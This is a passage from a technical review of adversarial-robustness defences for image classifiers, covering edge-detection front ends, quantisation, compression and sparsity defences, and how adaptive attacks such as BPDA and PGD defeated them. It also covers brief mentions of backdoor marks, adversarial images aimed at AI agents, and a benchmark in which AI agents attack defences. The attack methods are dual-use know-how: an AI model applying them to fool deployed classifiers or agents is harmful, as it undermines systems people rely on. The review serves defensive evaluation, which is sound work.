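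The table shows F-scores on 200 photographs. An F-score combines the share of marked edges that are real with the share of real edges that the detector marks. A perfect score is 1, and people score 0.80 on this test.

| Budget | Move away from correct map | Erase edges | Edges everywhere | Swap edges and blanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| 1/255 | 0.720 | 0.752 | 0.756 | 0.728 |
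| 4/255 | 0.636 | 0.702 | 0.684 | 0.445 |
| 8/255 | 0.588 | 0.645 | 0.642 | 0.332 |
| 16/255 | 0.545 | 0.573 | 0.580 | 0.312 |

The attack's goal strongly affects the result. At 8/255, someone who had only tried to move HED's output away from the correct map would have concluded that HED still worked moderately well.

Strong edges were the hardest to erase. In one photograph, a buffalo's high-contrast leg remained visible in the edge map, while the boundary between a mountain and the sky was easier to disturb. The attacker can also choose what appears in the edge map. In another example, a perturbation of at most eight brightness levels made the edge detector HED output an invented pattern and changed the answer of VGG16, an ordinary classifier, from "bighorn sheep" to "Indian elephant".

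A low F-score might exaggerate the damage. Correct outlines are only a few pixels wide, so an attack that shifted every outline slightly would lower the F-score while leaving the shapes recognisable. To check this, Cosgrove and Yuille measured how likely HED was to mark an edge at each distance from a real one. If an attack had shifted the outlines, this likelihood would have peaked some distance from the real edges, but it didn't for any of the attacks.

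### Edge perturbations fool other networks too

The same perturbations also lowered the accuracy of ImageNet classifiers that have no separate edge detector. Cosgrove and Yuille used the attack that marks edges everywhere, at 16/255, and randomly resized the image during the attack to help the perturbations transfer. VGG16's accuracy fell from 71.3% to 14.3%. Some transfer was expected there because HED is based on VGG16, but ResNet-50's accuracy also fell from 75.6% to 35.0%, and that of the much deeper ResNet-152 from 78.0% to 43.7%.

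The attack depended on how the noise was arranged. Without the resizing, ResNet-50's accuracy was 37.2% under the attack, but 71.4% when Cosgrove and Yuille shuffled the pixels of the noise. They found the same pattern in DeepLabv3+, a network that labels each pixel with the object it belongs to. The overlap between its labels and the correct regions fell from 0.822 to 0.553 under the attack, but only to 0.775 with shuffled noise.

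In the other direction, perturbations computed on ResNet-18, an ordinary classifier, made no difference to HED's F-score. This is a further reason to distrust tests that compute perturbations on an ordinary classifier and then extract the edges, because such perturbations may hardly disturb the edges even when others of the same size would ruin them.

Training a network to rely less on texture gave mixed results. Cosgrove and Yuille tested a ResNet-50 that had also been trained on images whose texture had been replaced. It did better than the ordinary ResNet-50 when the attack marked edges everywhere (48.8% versus 35.0%), but worse when the attack moved away from the correct edge map (41.0% versus 46.2%).

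### EdgeNetRob and EdgeGANRob

A damaged edge map does not necessarily lead to a wrong classification, so the complete system needs its own test. Sun and colleagues built two such systems. The basic one, EdgeNetRob, feeds the output of an edge detector to a classifier trained on edge maps.

EdgeGANRob adds a generator that redraws the picture from its edges before classification, much like Borji's second defence. The generator is first trained to produce realistic pictures, using a discriminator loss and a second loss that compares their features with those of real pictures. Then the generator and the classifier train together, with a classification loss added to make the generated pictures easier to classify. Neither EdgeGANRob nor EdgeNetRob needs adversarial examples during training, so EdgeNetRob in particular takes less computation to train than a network that has to be attacked at every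 step.

The attack targets the whole system, including the generator if there is one. For the Canny detector, Sun and colleagues use BPDA with a differentiable version of Canny. The table compares edge detectors within EdgeNetRob on Fashion MNIST at an attack budget of 25/255. RCF is a learned detector, and Robust Canny is the variant Sun and colleagues propose.

| System | Clean | FGSM | PGD-10 | PGD-40 |
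|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, full picture | 92.88% | 27.82% | 1.76% | 0.48% |
| Learned edges (RCF) | 90.15% | 50.07% | 3.37% | 0.18% |
| Canny edges | 88.32% | 66.98% | 54.07% | 39.99% |
| Robust Canny edges | 87.00% | 79.03% | 78.53% | 76.75% |
| Adversarial training, full picture | 86.99% | 78.99% | 74.79% | 72.62% |

Learned edges gave no protection, because a differentiable edge detector and the classifier after it form one longer network, and PGD can use gradients computed through all of it.

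Plain Canny edges raised accuracy under attack from the undefended network's 0.48% to 39.99%, but the attack still removed more than half of the system's clean accuracy. When Borji attacked a Fashion MNIST edge classifier without targeting the edge detector, accuracy fell by only about nine points, even at the larger budget of 32/255.

Robust Canny scored four points higher than adversarial training under PGD-40, with the same clean accuracy. If that figure is right, keeping only edges can protect a classifier as well as adversarial training does, at least on these images.

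### What the noise mask changes

Robust Canny adds one stage to the detector. Before thinning, it sets the edge strength to zero at every pixel where it is below a level $\alpha$. This is meant to remove the small responses that a perturbation causes. Sun and colleagues also report that stronger smoothing and higher thresholds increase robustness but somewhat reduce clean accuracy.

In the standard Canny detector, which rounds edge directions to four orientations, this mask does the same job as a higher threshold. Thinning compares each pixel with its two neighbours across the edge. A pixel with a strength above $\alpha$ beats a neighbour below $\alpha$ whether or not the mask has already set that neighbour to zero. The mask therefore never affects which of the stronger pixels survive thinning. With lower limit $\theta_l$ and upper limit $\theta_h$, the final edge map is exactly the one that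 plain Canny would produce with the limits

$$\theta_l' = \max(\theta_l, \alpha), \qquad \theta_h' = \max(\theta_h, \alpha).$$

If $\alpha$ is below the lower limit, the mask has no effect on the map.

This leaves two possible explanations for the 37-point gain over plain Canny. Robust Canny's settings may be stricter overall, so its maps contain fewer faint edges that an attacker could change. That would be real robustness, and it is consistent with the small drop in clean accuracy, from 88.32% to 87.00%. Alternatively, the extra stage may hinder the attack. If the attack's backward pass gives the mask a zero derivative wherever the strength is below $\alpha$, the attacker gets no information about where a new edge could appear, and part of the gain would be gradient masking.

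An evaluator could tell the two apart by leaving the mask out of the backward pass, or by attacking plain Canny with the equivalent limits. Both detectors produce the same edge map for every image, so if they feed the same classifier, any perturbation that works against one also works against the other.

Sun and colleagues offer some evidence for real robustness. In their example pictures, the attack fills plain Canny's edge map with noise but hardly changes Robust Canny's. Stricter thresholds should produce this result, but an attack that failed to find the perturbations that matter would produce it too.

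### Silhouettes and cluttered photographs

The advantage over adversarial training disappears on harder pictures. Each cell below gives the percentage accuracy on clean pictures, under PGD-10 and under PGD-40. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces, and Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of small photographs. The ImageNet baseline is a faster form of adversarial training.

| Dataset and budget | Adversarial training | EdgeNetRob | EdgeGANRob |
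|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST, 25/255 | 86.99 / 74.79 / 72.62 | 87.00 / 78.53 / 76.75 | 87.14 / 76.82 / 72.69 |
| CelebA, 8/255 | 92.75 / 82.55 / 81.31 | 94.51 / 84.36 / 82.81 | 95.88 / 88.12 / 84.60 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 76.50 / 45.80 / 44.15 | 79.21 / 45.26 / 33.08 | 76.25 / 46.72 / 37.15 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 4/255 | 48.10 / 23.65 / 22.31 | 48.20 / 24.52 / 19.53 | 44.30 / 23.15 / 13.55 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 55.45 / 30.48 / 30.20 | 64.13 / 31.23 / 22.73 | – |

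Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to how clear the edges are. Clarity should matter because, as the earlier margin calculation showed, an attacker can only add or remove edges whose contrast is close to the detector's threshold. A shirt in Fashion MNIST lies on a black background, so the threshold can be high without losing the outline. In a photograph of a grey cat on a grey carpet, the cat's outline may be no stronger than the carpet's pattern. A low threshold then keeps both, along with many pixels that the attacker can switch on or off, while a high threshold removes much of the cat's outline along with the pattern.

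With Robust Canny edges, the attack lowered accuracy by about 10 points on Fashion MNIST at a budget of 25/255, and by about 32 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, less than a third of that budget. The budget therefore doesn't explain the larger drop on CIFAR-10. The small size of CIFAR-10 images doesn't explain it either, since Fashion MNIST images are even smaller.

The CIFAR-10 figures in that comparison come from a separate experiment. On CIFAR-10 and the two ImageNet datasets, the systems in the table above do not use Robust Canny alone, because its maps left out too much. They also receive finer edges from a small network with three layers, a mixture that Sun and colleagues call Combined Edge. On CIFAR-10, they tested the two sources of edges separately and together:

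| Classifier's input | Clean | PGD-40 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust Canny edges | 67.85% | 36.31% |
| Learned edges | 87.11% | 0.82% |
| Combined Edge | 79.21% | 33.08% |
| Full picture, adversarial training | 76.50% | 44.15% |

On Fashion MNIST, replacing learned edges with Robust Canny edges lowers clean accuracy by about 3 points and raises accuracy under attack by about 77. On CIFAR-10, the same change lowers clean accuracy by 19 points and raises accuracy under attack by only 35. Adversarial training on full CIFAR-10 images gives higher accuracy than Robust Canny edges, both with and without an attack.

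Combined Edge recovers 11 points of clean accuracy and loses 3 under attack. Adding the learned edges makes the system more useful, but also a less direct test of whether edges alone protect it. A network that sees only the learned edges reaches 87.11% accuracy, close to the 91.89% of an ordinary network that sees the full picture. The learned edges evidently retain most of what a classifier uses, including what an attacker can exploit.

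Redrawing the picture from its edges does not reliably improve clean accuracy. EdgeGANRob had slightly higher accuracy than EdgeNetRob on Fashion MNIST and CelebA, but lower on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. Its generator, like Borji's, can't restore what the edge detector discarded. Where accuracy improved, the redrawn picture or the joint training probably made the same information easier for the classifier to use.

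Sun and colleagues also tested damage that does not target the classifier, such as fog, blur and random noise. EdgeNetRob did better than an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 (71.73% against 67.15%) and slightly better on ImageNet (25.10% against 23.30%), but worse on Tiny ImageNet (22.60% against 27.43%).

Sun and colleagues found a larger benefit against backdoor attacks, in which someone plants a small mark in the training pictures so that the network later gives a chosen answer whenever the mark appears. On Fashion MNIST, such a mark succeeded 94.30% of the time on the ordinary network and 0.12% of the time on EdgeNetRob. The edge detector helps by removing part of the mark, but on Tiny ImageNet, one of the marks still succeeded 55.54% of the time. The marks came from an earlier study, so these results do not cover an attacker who designs a mark to survive edge detection.

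### From 10 steps to 40

The PGD-10 and PGD-40 results suggest that the attack was still improving when it stopped. On CIFAR-10, EdgeNetRob lost 12.2 points between 10 and 40 steps, while the adversarially trained network lost 1.7. On ImageNet, EdgeNetRob lost 8.5 points and the adversarially trained network lost 0.3. EdgeGANRob lost nearly 10 points on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet.

After 10 attack steps, EdgeNetRob appeared to match the baseline, adversarial training on photographs. It was slightly ahead on ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet and half a point behind on CIFAR-10. After 40 steps, it was behind on all three, by between 3 and 11 points.

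BPDA probably accounts for some of the difference. Athalye and colleagues found that an attack with approximate gradients, such as BPDA, often needs more steps than one with exact gradients. The adversarially trained networks have exact gradients, so 10 steps may be nearly enough to attack them, while 40 may be too few to attack a system behind a Canny detector.

It is hard to guess where the accuracy would level off. Accuracy usually falls more slowly as an attack runs longer, as it did in Räber and colleagues' tests of the compression method CRDR. If every fourfold increase in steps instead removed another 12 points, EdgeNetRob would be at about 21% on CIFAR-10 after 160 steps and about 9% after 640. It is safe to conclude only that EdgeNetRob's robust accuracy is at most 33.08% on CIFAR-10 and at most 22.73% on ImageNet, and it could be much lower.

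The Fashion MNIST result looks more settled. EdgeNetRob lost 1.8 points of accuracy between 10 and 40 attack steps, and the adversarially trained network lost 2.2. Such a small drop can mean that the attack has found nearly all the adversarial examples that exist, or that it is stuck. Plain Canny lost 14 points over the same range, so its 39.99% accuracy is probably too high as well.

### The gradient-free check

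Sun and colleagues used SPSA to check whether their adaptive attack had got stuck. SPSA estimates the gradient by querying the model with small random changes to the input. It succeeded against the ordinary network, but on Fashion MNIST and CelebA both edge-based systems withstood it better than adversarial training did. They concluded that their adaptive attack was strong enough.

The check has some value, because masked gradients would have been clear if SPSA had beaten the BPDA attack. But SPSA's success against an ordinary network does not show that it works through a Canny detector, where its gradient estimate is zero whenever the shifts are too small to move a pixel across a threshold.

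It also doesn't address the main doubt about the photographs. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the BPDA attack clearly works, because accuracy keeps falling as it runs, but it still needs to be run until the curve flattens, preferably with several random starts, the margin loss and no mask in the backward pass. On Fashion MNIST, the SPSA results, the flat PGD curve and the high contrast of the pictures all suggest that the robustness is real, but a stronger attack or a certificate is still needed to confirm the 76.75% figure.

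### Later defences that use edges

Later work has mostly kept the full image and used edges as a supplement. Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2024) add a branch for edge features to ordinary networks and report higher accuracy under FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack. The network in *The Shape of Events* learns to rely on edges by imitating a teacher. It has no edge detector that could block gradients, so ordinary PGD is a reasonable test. The paper claims an advantage only for perturbations of up to 1/255, a single brightness level, and does not test larger ones. Its main model's clean accuracy also drops from 73.9% to 69.7%.

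*Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* describes the best-documented recent case, a method that cleans images using a diffusion model guided by Canny edges. Its main result is 74.19% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255, and it scored 74.3% on a smaller set of images at 8/255. Doubling the perturbation limit should lower accuracy, so AutoAttack probably targeted the classifier without the cleaning step.

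An attack designed for diffusion-based cleaning did more damage. With only 10 steps at 8/255, it cut accuracy to 59.0% with a ResNet-50 classifier and 34.1% with a vision transformer. Even the 59.0% is weak evidence that edges protect the classifier, because most of the protection comes from the diffusion model. In a test on 500 pictures at 4/255, adding the edge guidance to the otherwise complete method raised accuracy from 72.6% to 75.0%, a difference of 12 pictures.

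Other cleaning methods have performed poorly against attackers with better gradients. *FlowPure* (2025) compared several of them, including its own, under an attack that uses exact gradients of a substitute for the cleaning process. This attack was stronger than BPDA, which uses approximate gradients. Robust accuracy fell to 43% on CIFAR-10 and below 17% on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes. *FlowPure* concludes that none of the methods is effective against such an attacker.

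### Compared with current robust networks

Adversarial training has improved greatly since Sun and colleagues ran their comparison. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests robust models with AutoAttack, and *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 of them for CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255. In the March 2026 data that *Auto-ART* (2026) uses, one network has a clean accuracy of 88.74% and a robust accuracy of 66.10%. At the same budget, EdgeNetRob has a clean accuracy of 79.21% and a robust accuracy of at most 33.08%.

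Some newer methods have even higher reported accuracy. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes a randomised network with 86.81% clean accuracy and 76.63% under a version of AutoAttack for randomised defences. Accuracy fell to 76.10% under PGD with 100 steps, and the paper warns that stronger adaptive attacks may lower it further.

The gap is even wider on ImageNet. At 4/255, an adversarially trained network listed in *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* has 77.96% clean accuracy and 59.64% under AutoAttack, compared with 64.13% and at most 22.73% for EdgeNetRob. Larger networks and better training probably explain part of this, since the adversarially trained baselines in Sun and colleagues' study reached only 44.15% on CIFAR-10 and 30.20% on ImageNet. An edge-based classifier might benefit from the same improvements, but they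 would not restore outlines that its edge detector had dropped.

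## Re-tests of defences that quantise, compress or sparsify images

Edge extraction is one way to discard part of an image, and researchers have re-tested several others with attacks built for them. Most of the results come from two reviews. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose designers reported white-box robustness but did not prove it. Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen later defences from three conferences of the same rank, each to illustrate a different idea. The table lists the main re-tested defences that reduce either the image or the signals a network computes from it.

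| Defence | What it reduces | Test | Designers' figure | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Brightness levels | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Brightness levels | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 80% | 30% |
| Best of five image transformations | Fine detail | ImageNet, L2 | over 60% | 0% |
| Sparse Fourier transform | Weak cosine waves | MNIST, L0 | over 75% with 55 pixels changed | median of 14.8 changed pixels is enough |
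| ME-Net | Pixels, at random | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35% | 15% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | Pixels, at random | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50% | 32% |
| EMPIR | Precision inside the network | CIFAR-10 | 13.5% at 0.1 | 1.5% at 0.031 |
| k-winners-take-all | Active units inside the network | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 13.1% | 0% |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | Active units inside the network | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% |

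A budget of 0.031 is practically the same as 8/255. The designers' figures for ME-Net are those Tramèr and colleagues got by repeating the designers' attack.

### Thermometer encoding

Thermometer encoding turns each brightness value into a row of bits. It was meant to break the near-linear behaviour that lets many tiny changes add up. Because bits have no useful gradient, the original tests used a specially designed search method, which left 50% of pictures correctly classified. When Athalye and colleagues attacked the defence with BPDA, accuracy fell to 1% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031, no better than an ordinary network.

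The encoding leaves enough values unprotected for an attack to succeed. With ten levels, a bit switches on at 0.1, another at 0.2, and so on up to 0.9. An attacker who can change each value by up to 0.031 can flip a bit wherever the value is within 0.031 of one of these nine boundaries. That covers about 56% of evenly spread values, or some 1,700 of the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 picture. The encoding fully protects the other 44%.

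Adversarial training seemed to make the encoding much stronger. The designers reported 80% accuracy for a network trained on perturbations from their own search, but Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding keeps about 50% at the same perturbation budget, so adding the encoding lowered accuracy by about 20 points. The network had learned to resist a weak attack. The designers' own results suggested this weakness, because their direct attack left accuracy at 80% despite having full access to the system, while perturbations computed on an ordinary adversarially trained network lowered it to 67%.

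### Compressing and restoring photographs

Another team at the same conference tried five transformations on ImageNet pictures. The first three were cropping and rescaling, using fewer bits per colour, and JPEG compression. The fourth, total-variation minimisation, drops pixels at random and fills the gaps so that neighbouring pixels differ as little as possible. The fifth, image quilting, replaces small patches of the picture with patches from clean pictures.

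Quilting seems the hardest to attack, because the attacker's pixels do not reach the classifier wherever a clean patch replaces them. Those pixels can still affect which clean patch is chosen, much as a perturbation affects which edges a Canny detector finds.

The best transformations kept over 60% accuracy under the team's strongest attack. The team attributed the failure of its white-box attacks largely to the attacker not knowing the random choices. Athalye and colleagues used the identity stand-in for bit reduction and JPEG, averaged over random draws for cropping, and combined the two techniques for the two restoration methods. They aimed to make the classifier assign each picture to a randomly chosen class, which is harder than causing any error. The attack succeeded every time, and accuracy behind the strongest defence fell to 0%.

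The attack changed the pictures very little. Athalye and colleagues' summary table lists a root-mean-square change of 0.005 per pixel, little more than one brightness level. Their text gives 0.05, about thirteen levels, but the smaller figure fits the limit they used, a perturbation whose length as a vector of pixel values is 1% of the picture's. They acknowledge that quilting may hold up better against an attacker who does not know exactly how it works, but that protection would depend on keeping the procedure secret.

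Two more defences alter each picture to make it more likely under a generative model. One of them, PixelDefend, does this for CIFAR-10. Its designers reported 46% accuracy and argued that attacking the whole system end to end was too difficult, because the gradients vanish and the attack needs a lot of computation. BPDA reduced accuracy to 9%.

Defense-GAN replaces a handwritten digit with the closest one that a trained generator can draw, keeping only the generator's input code for that drawing. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial digits among the generator's own drawings. A perfect Defense-GAN would return such a digit unchanged and the classifier would then misclassify it, so the principle behind the defence gives no protection. The real system finds the closest drawing only approximately and may return a different one, so this attack failed against it. A second attack, using BPDA,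 succeeded on only 45% of digits. Defense-GAN's resistance on the other 55% is therefore a side effect of its imprecise search, and a more precise search could weaken the defence.

Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of them completely and Defense-GAN in part. Not all seven reduce the image. One only resizes and pads it at random, and another is a detection method that its designers did not intend as a defence. The remaining two use adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not lower their reported accuracies. Their table gives 47% accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.031 for one and 15% at 0.015 for the other.

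### Keeping only the strongest waves

The robust sparse Fourier transform closely resembles the sparse front end in the theorem on the sparsity ratio. It rewrites a picture of a digit as a sum of cosine waves, keeps the strongest few, rebuilds the picture from them and repeats the process several times. Its designers trained a classifier on the rebuilt pictures and reported over 75% accuracy against an attacker who can change 55 of the 784 pixels in any way.

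Tramèr and colleagues doubted the defence before testing it, because earlier research had found that changing 25 pixels is enough to make people read a different digit. The defence's designers had computed their perturbations on a classifier without the front end. Every operation in the front end is differentiable, so Tramèr and colleagues ran the L0 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack directly on the whole system. The median successful attack changed 14.8 pixels, compared with a published figure of 15 for an undefended network.

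One possible reason the front end did not help is that changes to several pixels can add up in a single wave. Changing one pixel from black to white shifts the strength of any wave by at most 2/28, or about 0.07, a change small enough for a compression step to drop easily. But an attacker who knows which waves the front end will keep can change fifteen pixels on the crests and troughs of one of them and shift its strength by about 1.

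Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' sparse-coding front end did better, keeping 61% accuracy on MNIST under an L-infinity attack that took the defence into account. The two results are compatible because an L-infinity attacker has to spread many small changes across the picture, which a sparse front end can weaken, while an L0 attacker can make a few large changes exactly where they matter. However, the 61% comes from the front end's own designers, and the other defences in this section also had respectable figures before other researchers attacked them.

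### Dropping pixels at random

ME-Net randomly discards a large share of an image's pixels and estimates the missing ones by treating the image as a low-rank table, in which every row is a mixture of a few basic rows. Its designers trained a classifier on many such reconstructions. They tested the defence more thoroughly than many designers do, using black-box attacks, BPDA and two adaptive attacks of their own. Both adaptive attacks were less effective than plain BPDA, which suggests that these attacks were poorly suited to the defence.

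The designers' BPDA attack used only one random mask at each step. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 40 masks, accuracy fell from 35% to 15%, and to 13% for a version with a different reconstruction method. The adversarially trained version fell from 50% to 32%, although adversarial training alone keeps over 40% with the same kind of network. As with thermometer encoding, the attack used in training had been too weak.

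While looking for bugs in their attack, Tramèr and colleagues were surprised to find that the reconstruction step's output was nearly identical to the picture with the pixels missing. They were also surprised that they could not push the classifier's accuracy below 10% when they attacked it on its own, without masking, because a network with ordinary training normally ends up near zero at this budget.

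ME-Net's designers had argued that training on damaged images teaches a network somewhat more robust features, and Tramèr and colleagues think this result supports that claim. If so, much of the remaining robustness comes from the training. Masking images at test time may add only a few points, since the full system kept 15% and the classifier alone about 10%.

### Sparsity and rounding inside the network

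Some defences discard information inside the network rather than in the image. Stochastic activation pruning sets some of a network's internal values to zero at random. Its designers had tested it only against single-step gradient attacks. Athalye and colleagues used an attack with many steps, averaging ten gradients at each, and accuracy fell to 9% at a perturbation budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031.

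K-winners-take-all instead applies a fixed rule that keeps the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tramèr and colleagues tested a version that keeps one value in ten. The designers chose this rule because its output can jump when a tiny change to the picture alters which values are kept. A Canny detector can jump in a similar way, because a tiny change can alter which pixels survive thinning. When Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss close to a clean picture, it stayed flat, jumped and stayed flat again, all within a change of 0.1% of the brightness range. The gradient measures the slope only on the current flat stretch, so it can't be used to predict the next jump.

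Standard PGD with 400 steps seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. Tramèr and colleagues then smoothed out the jumps in the loss by estimating its average slope from 20,000 random points around the picture. After 100 steps using this estimate, accuracy was 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training without the rule would have kept accuracy above 40%, so the rule removed nearly all of that training's benefit. The designers' strongest black-box test had been a transfer attack from a separately trained network. Tramèr and colleagues note that such attacks typically succeed less than half the time, even when the target is not robust.

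EMPIR, the third defence of this kind, rounds the numbers a network computes with. Three networks vote on each CIFAR-10 picture, one at full precision and two that store each internal signal in two bits, so it can take only four values. The EMPIR paper already used a BPDA-style gradient for the rounding and reported 13.5% accuracy at a budget of 0.1. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three networks' probabilities, ran PGD for 100 steps and cut accuracy to 1.5% at less than a third of that budget. They had expected to need a better loss, since an average is not the same as a majority vote, but the simple average was enough.

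### Four resolutions at once

By 2024 designers knew about these failures, and *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) offered a new kind of evidence for a defence that also had no adversarial training. The network receives four copies of each CIFAR picture, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side, scaled to the same size and stacked. Each copy also receives random noise, a shift of up to three pixels and small changes of contrast and colour. The design imitates the human eye, which constantly makes small movements and sees the edges of its field only coarsely.

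The second part of the defence combines predictions from several of the network's layers, because an attack that makes the final layer classify a dog as a car often leaves earlier layers still indicating a dog. Fort and Lakshminarayanan combine the predictions with a rule called CrossMax. For each class, it uses one of the higher scores but not the highest, so that one overconfident layer can't decide the result. They reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255. Adding light adversarial training raised these figures to 78% and 51%.

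Fort and Lakshminarayanan suggest that the stack reduces the number of dimensions available to an attacker, but an L-infinity attacker can still change each pixel of the coarse copies by as much as a pixel of the original. Each pixel of the 4-by-4 copy is the average of 64 original pixels. Averaging shrinks independent random noise by a factor of eight, but an attacker who brightens all 64 pixels by 8/255 brightens the coarse pixel by the same amount. The stack also includes the sharpest copy, so the design hides fine detail only with noise.

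The adaptive attack by Zhang and colleagues, which bypasses CrossMax when it computes gradients, left about 11% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it went through these stages:

| Attack on CIFAR-100 at 8/255 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 34.6% |
| Perturbations computed without CrossMax | 22.2% |
| Averaging over the randomness as well | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 13.8% |

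Zhang and colleagues measured these figures on 100 pictures, so each could be off by several points, but an error of that size would not make the original result hold. They could not test the 78% and 51% versions because the designers had not released the adversarially trained models or their code. Fort himself found the bug that had made the first version of the re-test too strong.

The new evidence for the defence was that attacks on it look meaningful. If an optimiser starts from a blank picture and pushes the network towards "cat", something like a cat appears. Fort and Lakshminarayanan hypothesise that a model whose adversarial perturbations make sense to people will also be robust. Some of the perturbations that Zhang and colleagues found do make sense, including one that turns a cat into a dog. But the perturbations change no pixel by more than eight brightness levels, and the network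 still gets nearly nine pictures in ten wrong. ME-Net also had interpretable gradients but little robustness. Zhang and colleagues conclude that arguments from human vision can help to build intuition for a defence but can't replace testing it with an attack. The same caution applies to the argument that edges must be robust because people recognise outlines.

A network can also mask its gradients without discarding anything. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes strong masking in classifiers with a trained front end that is differentiable everywhere and contains nothing like JPEG. An evaluator who checks only for rounding and thresholds would miss this masking.

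### Six filters on compact networks

Weak tests of image filters still appear. *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* (Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues, 2026) tested six filters on three ImageNet networks. MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0 are compact networks for small devices such as cameras, and ResNet50 is a larger, conventional one. "Edge" in the title refers to these devices, not to outlines.

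Mukta and colleagues used the FGSM attack and state that the attacker did not know about the filters. The filters' success rates are therefore upper bounds on the protection they provide. The table gives the share of attacked images for which a filter restored the correct classification at the smallest perturbation budget.

| Filter | ResNet50 | MobileNetV2 | EfficientNetB0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four bits per colour | 52.2% | 16.3% | 0.2% |
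| Blur, then JPEG | 31.2% | 26.0% | 0.0% |
| Strong blur | 29.1% | 17.6% | 0.4% |
| Median of each 5-by-5 block | 22.1% | 13.2% | 0.0% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 22.1% | 18.3% | 0.6% |
| Halving the size, then enlarging | 15.7% | 5.5% | 0.4% |

The filters' failure against FGSM is informative because FGSM is a weak attack, and a stronger one could only do better. At larger perturbation budgets, every filter restored fewer than 9% of the answers for MobileNetV2. Mukta and colleagues conclude that devices relying on these filters are effectively unprotected, and they attribute the gap between the networks to differences in network design. Compact networks filter each channel separately before mixing the channels, which might align their weaknesses more closely with FGSM's single step.

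The figures for EfficientNetB0 may have a simpler cause, which is that the attacked pictures reached the network on the wrong scale. The network would then misclassify nearly all of them at every budget, and no filter would help. FGSM fooled it on 100% of pictures at a budget of 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is nominally about an eighth of one brightness level. The reported similarity between clean and attacked pictures was also the same at every budget, and it corresponds to a typical difference of 59% of the brightness range, which a perturbation of 0.001 could not cause. Mukta and colleagues attribute this to the network's internal scaling and leave those similarity figures out of their comparison. Running the attack code with a budget of zero would show whether the pictures were on the wrong scale.

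The filters also lowered accuracy on clean pictures. EfficientNetB0 had classified all of them correctly, but it got only 57% right after they were reduced to four bits per colour, and 55% after median filtering. Mukta and colleagues propose using this effect to detect attacks, since filtering changes the answers for clean pictures more often than it corrects those for attacked ones. However, their detection rule flags pictures whose output changes a lot under filtering. They report that attacked pictures keep their outputs, and if so, the rule would mostly flag clean ones.

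### JPEG against an attacker who expects it

JPEG gave almost no protection once Räber and colleagues adapted their attack to it, but it did somewhat better in a recent test on robots. *DRIFT* (2026) describes an adversarial patch, a small image region that the attacker controls completely, which makes a robot fail at tasks such as moving objects. JPEG at quality 50 reduced the attack's success rate to 2%. When the attacker included JPEG in the optimisation, the rate rose to 28.7%, still well below the rate without compression. *DRIFT* recommends JPEG as a lightweight mitigation but not as a general defence. The result does not carry over directly to classifiers under an L-infinity budget, because that budget lets the attacker change every pixel slightly rather than control one region completely.

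JPEG's protection also depends on which quality settings the attacker has prepared for. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) studies attacks on images that AI agents receive, such as web pages, optimised to survive a range of JPEG qualities. Accuracy under attack was 60.1% at quality 30 and 76.7% at quality 10, both below the attacker's range. Widening the range lowered the accuracy at quality 20. An attacker who knows the defence's setting can include it in the range, so accuracy measured outside the range depends on the attacker having guessed wrong.

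Some researchers now acknowledge when they have tested a defence only against attacks that don't account for it. *MissClick* (2026) attacks models that look at a screenshot and decide where to click. JPEG compression and a mild blur cut the attack's success rate from 75% to below 21% on one model, and from 73% to below 17% on another. The paper states that the attack did not take either filter into account and that the results do not establish robustness against an attack that does.

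### Automating the re-tests

All these re-tests needed experts, and experts have not kept up with the number of published defences. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (*AutoAdvExBench*, 2025) therefore asked whether AI agents could do the work. They searched more than 600,000 papers and picked 211 varied defences with public code. They could not get most of the code to run within a few hours, usually because it depended on outdated software. This left 51 working implementations from 46 papers.

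An agent received the code and had to produce perturbed pictures within a standard budget. It counted as successful if it reduced accuracy to less than half of the clean figure. The best agent in the March 2025 version, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 defences, or 21%. The work had four steps, which show where it got stuck:

| Step | Defences for which the best agent completed it |
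|---|---|
| Run the defence as a function from picture to answer | 31 |
| Make that function differentiable | 22 |
| Mount a working one-step attack | 13 |
| Mount a working many-step attack | 11 |

When an agent could run a defence but not differentiate it, the cause was nearly always a component with no straightforward differentiable version. Other failures came from gradients that existed but gave no useful direction for an attack. One agent replaced a non-differentiable step with an invented gradient that just added up the input pixels. The same obstacles had misled many designers of defences.

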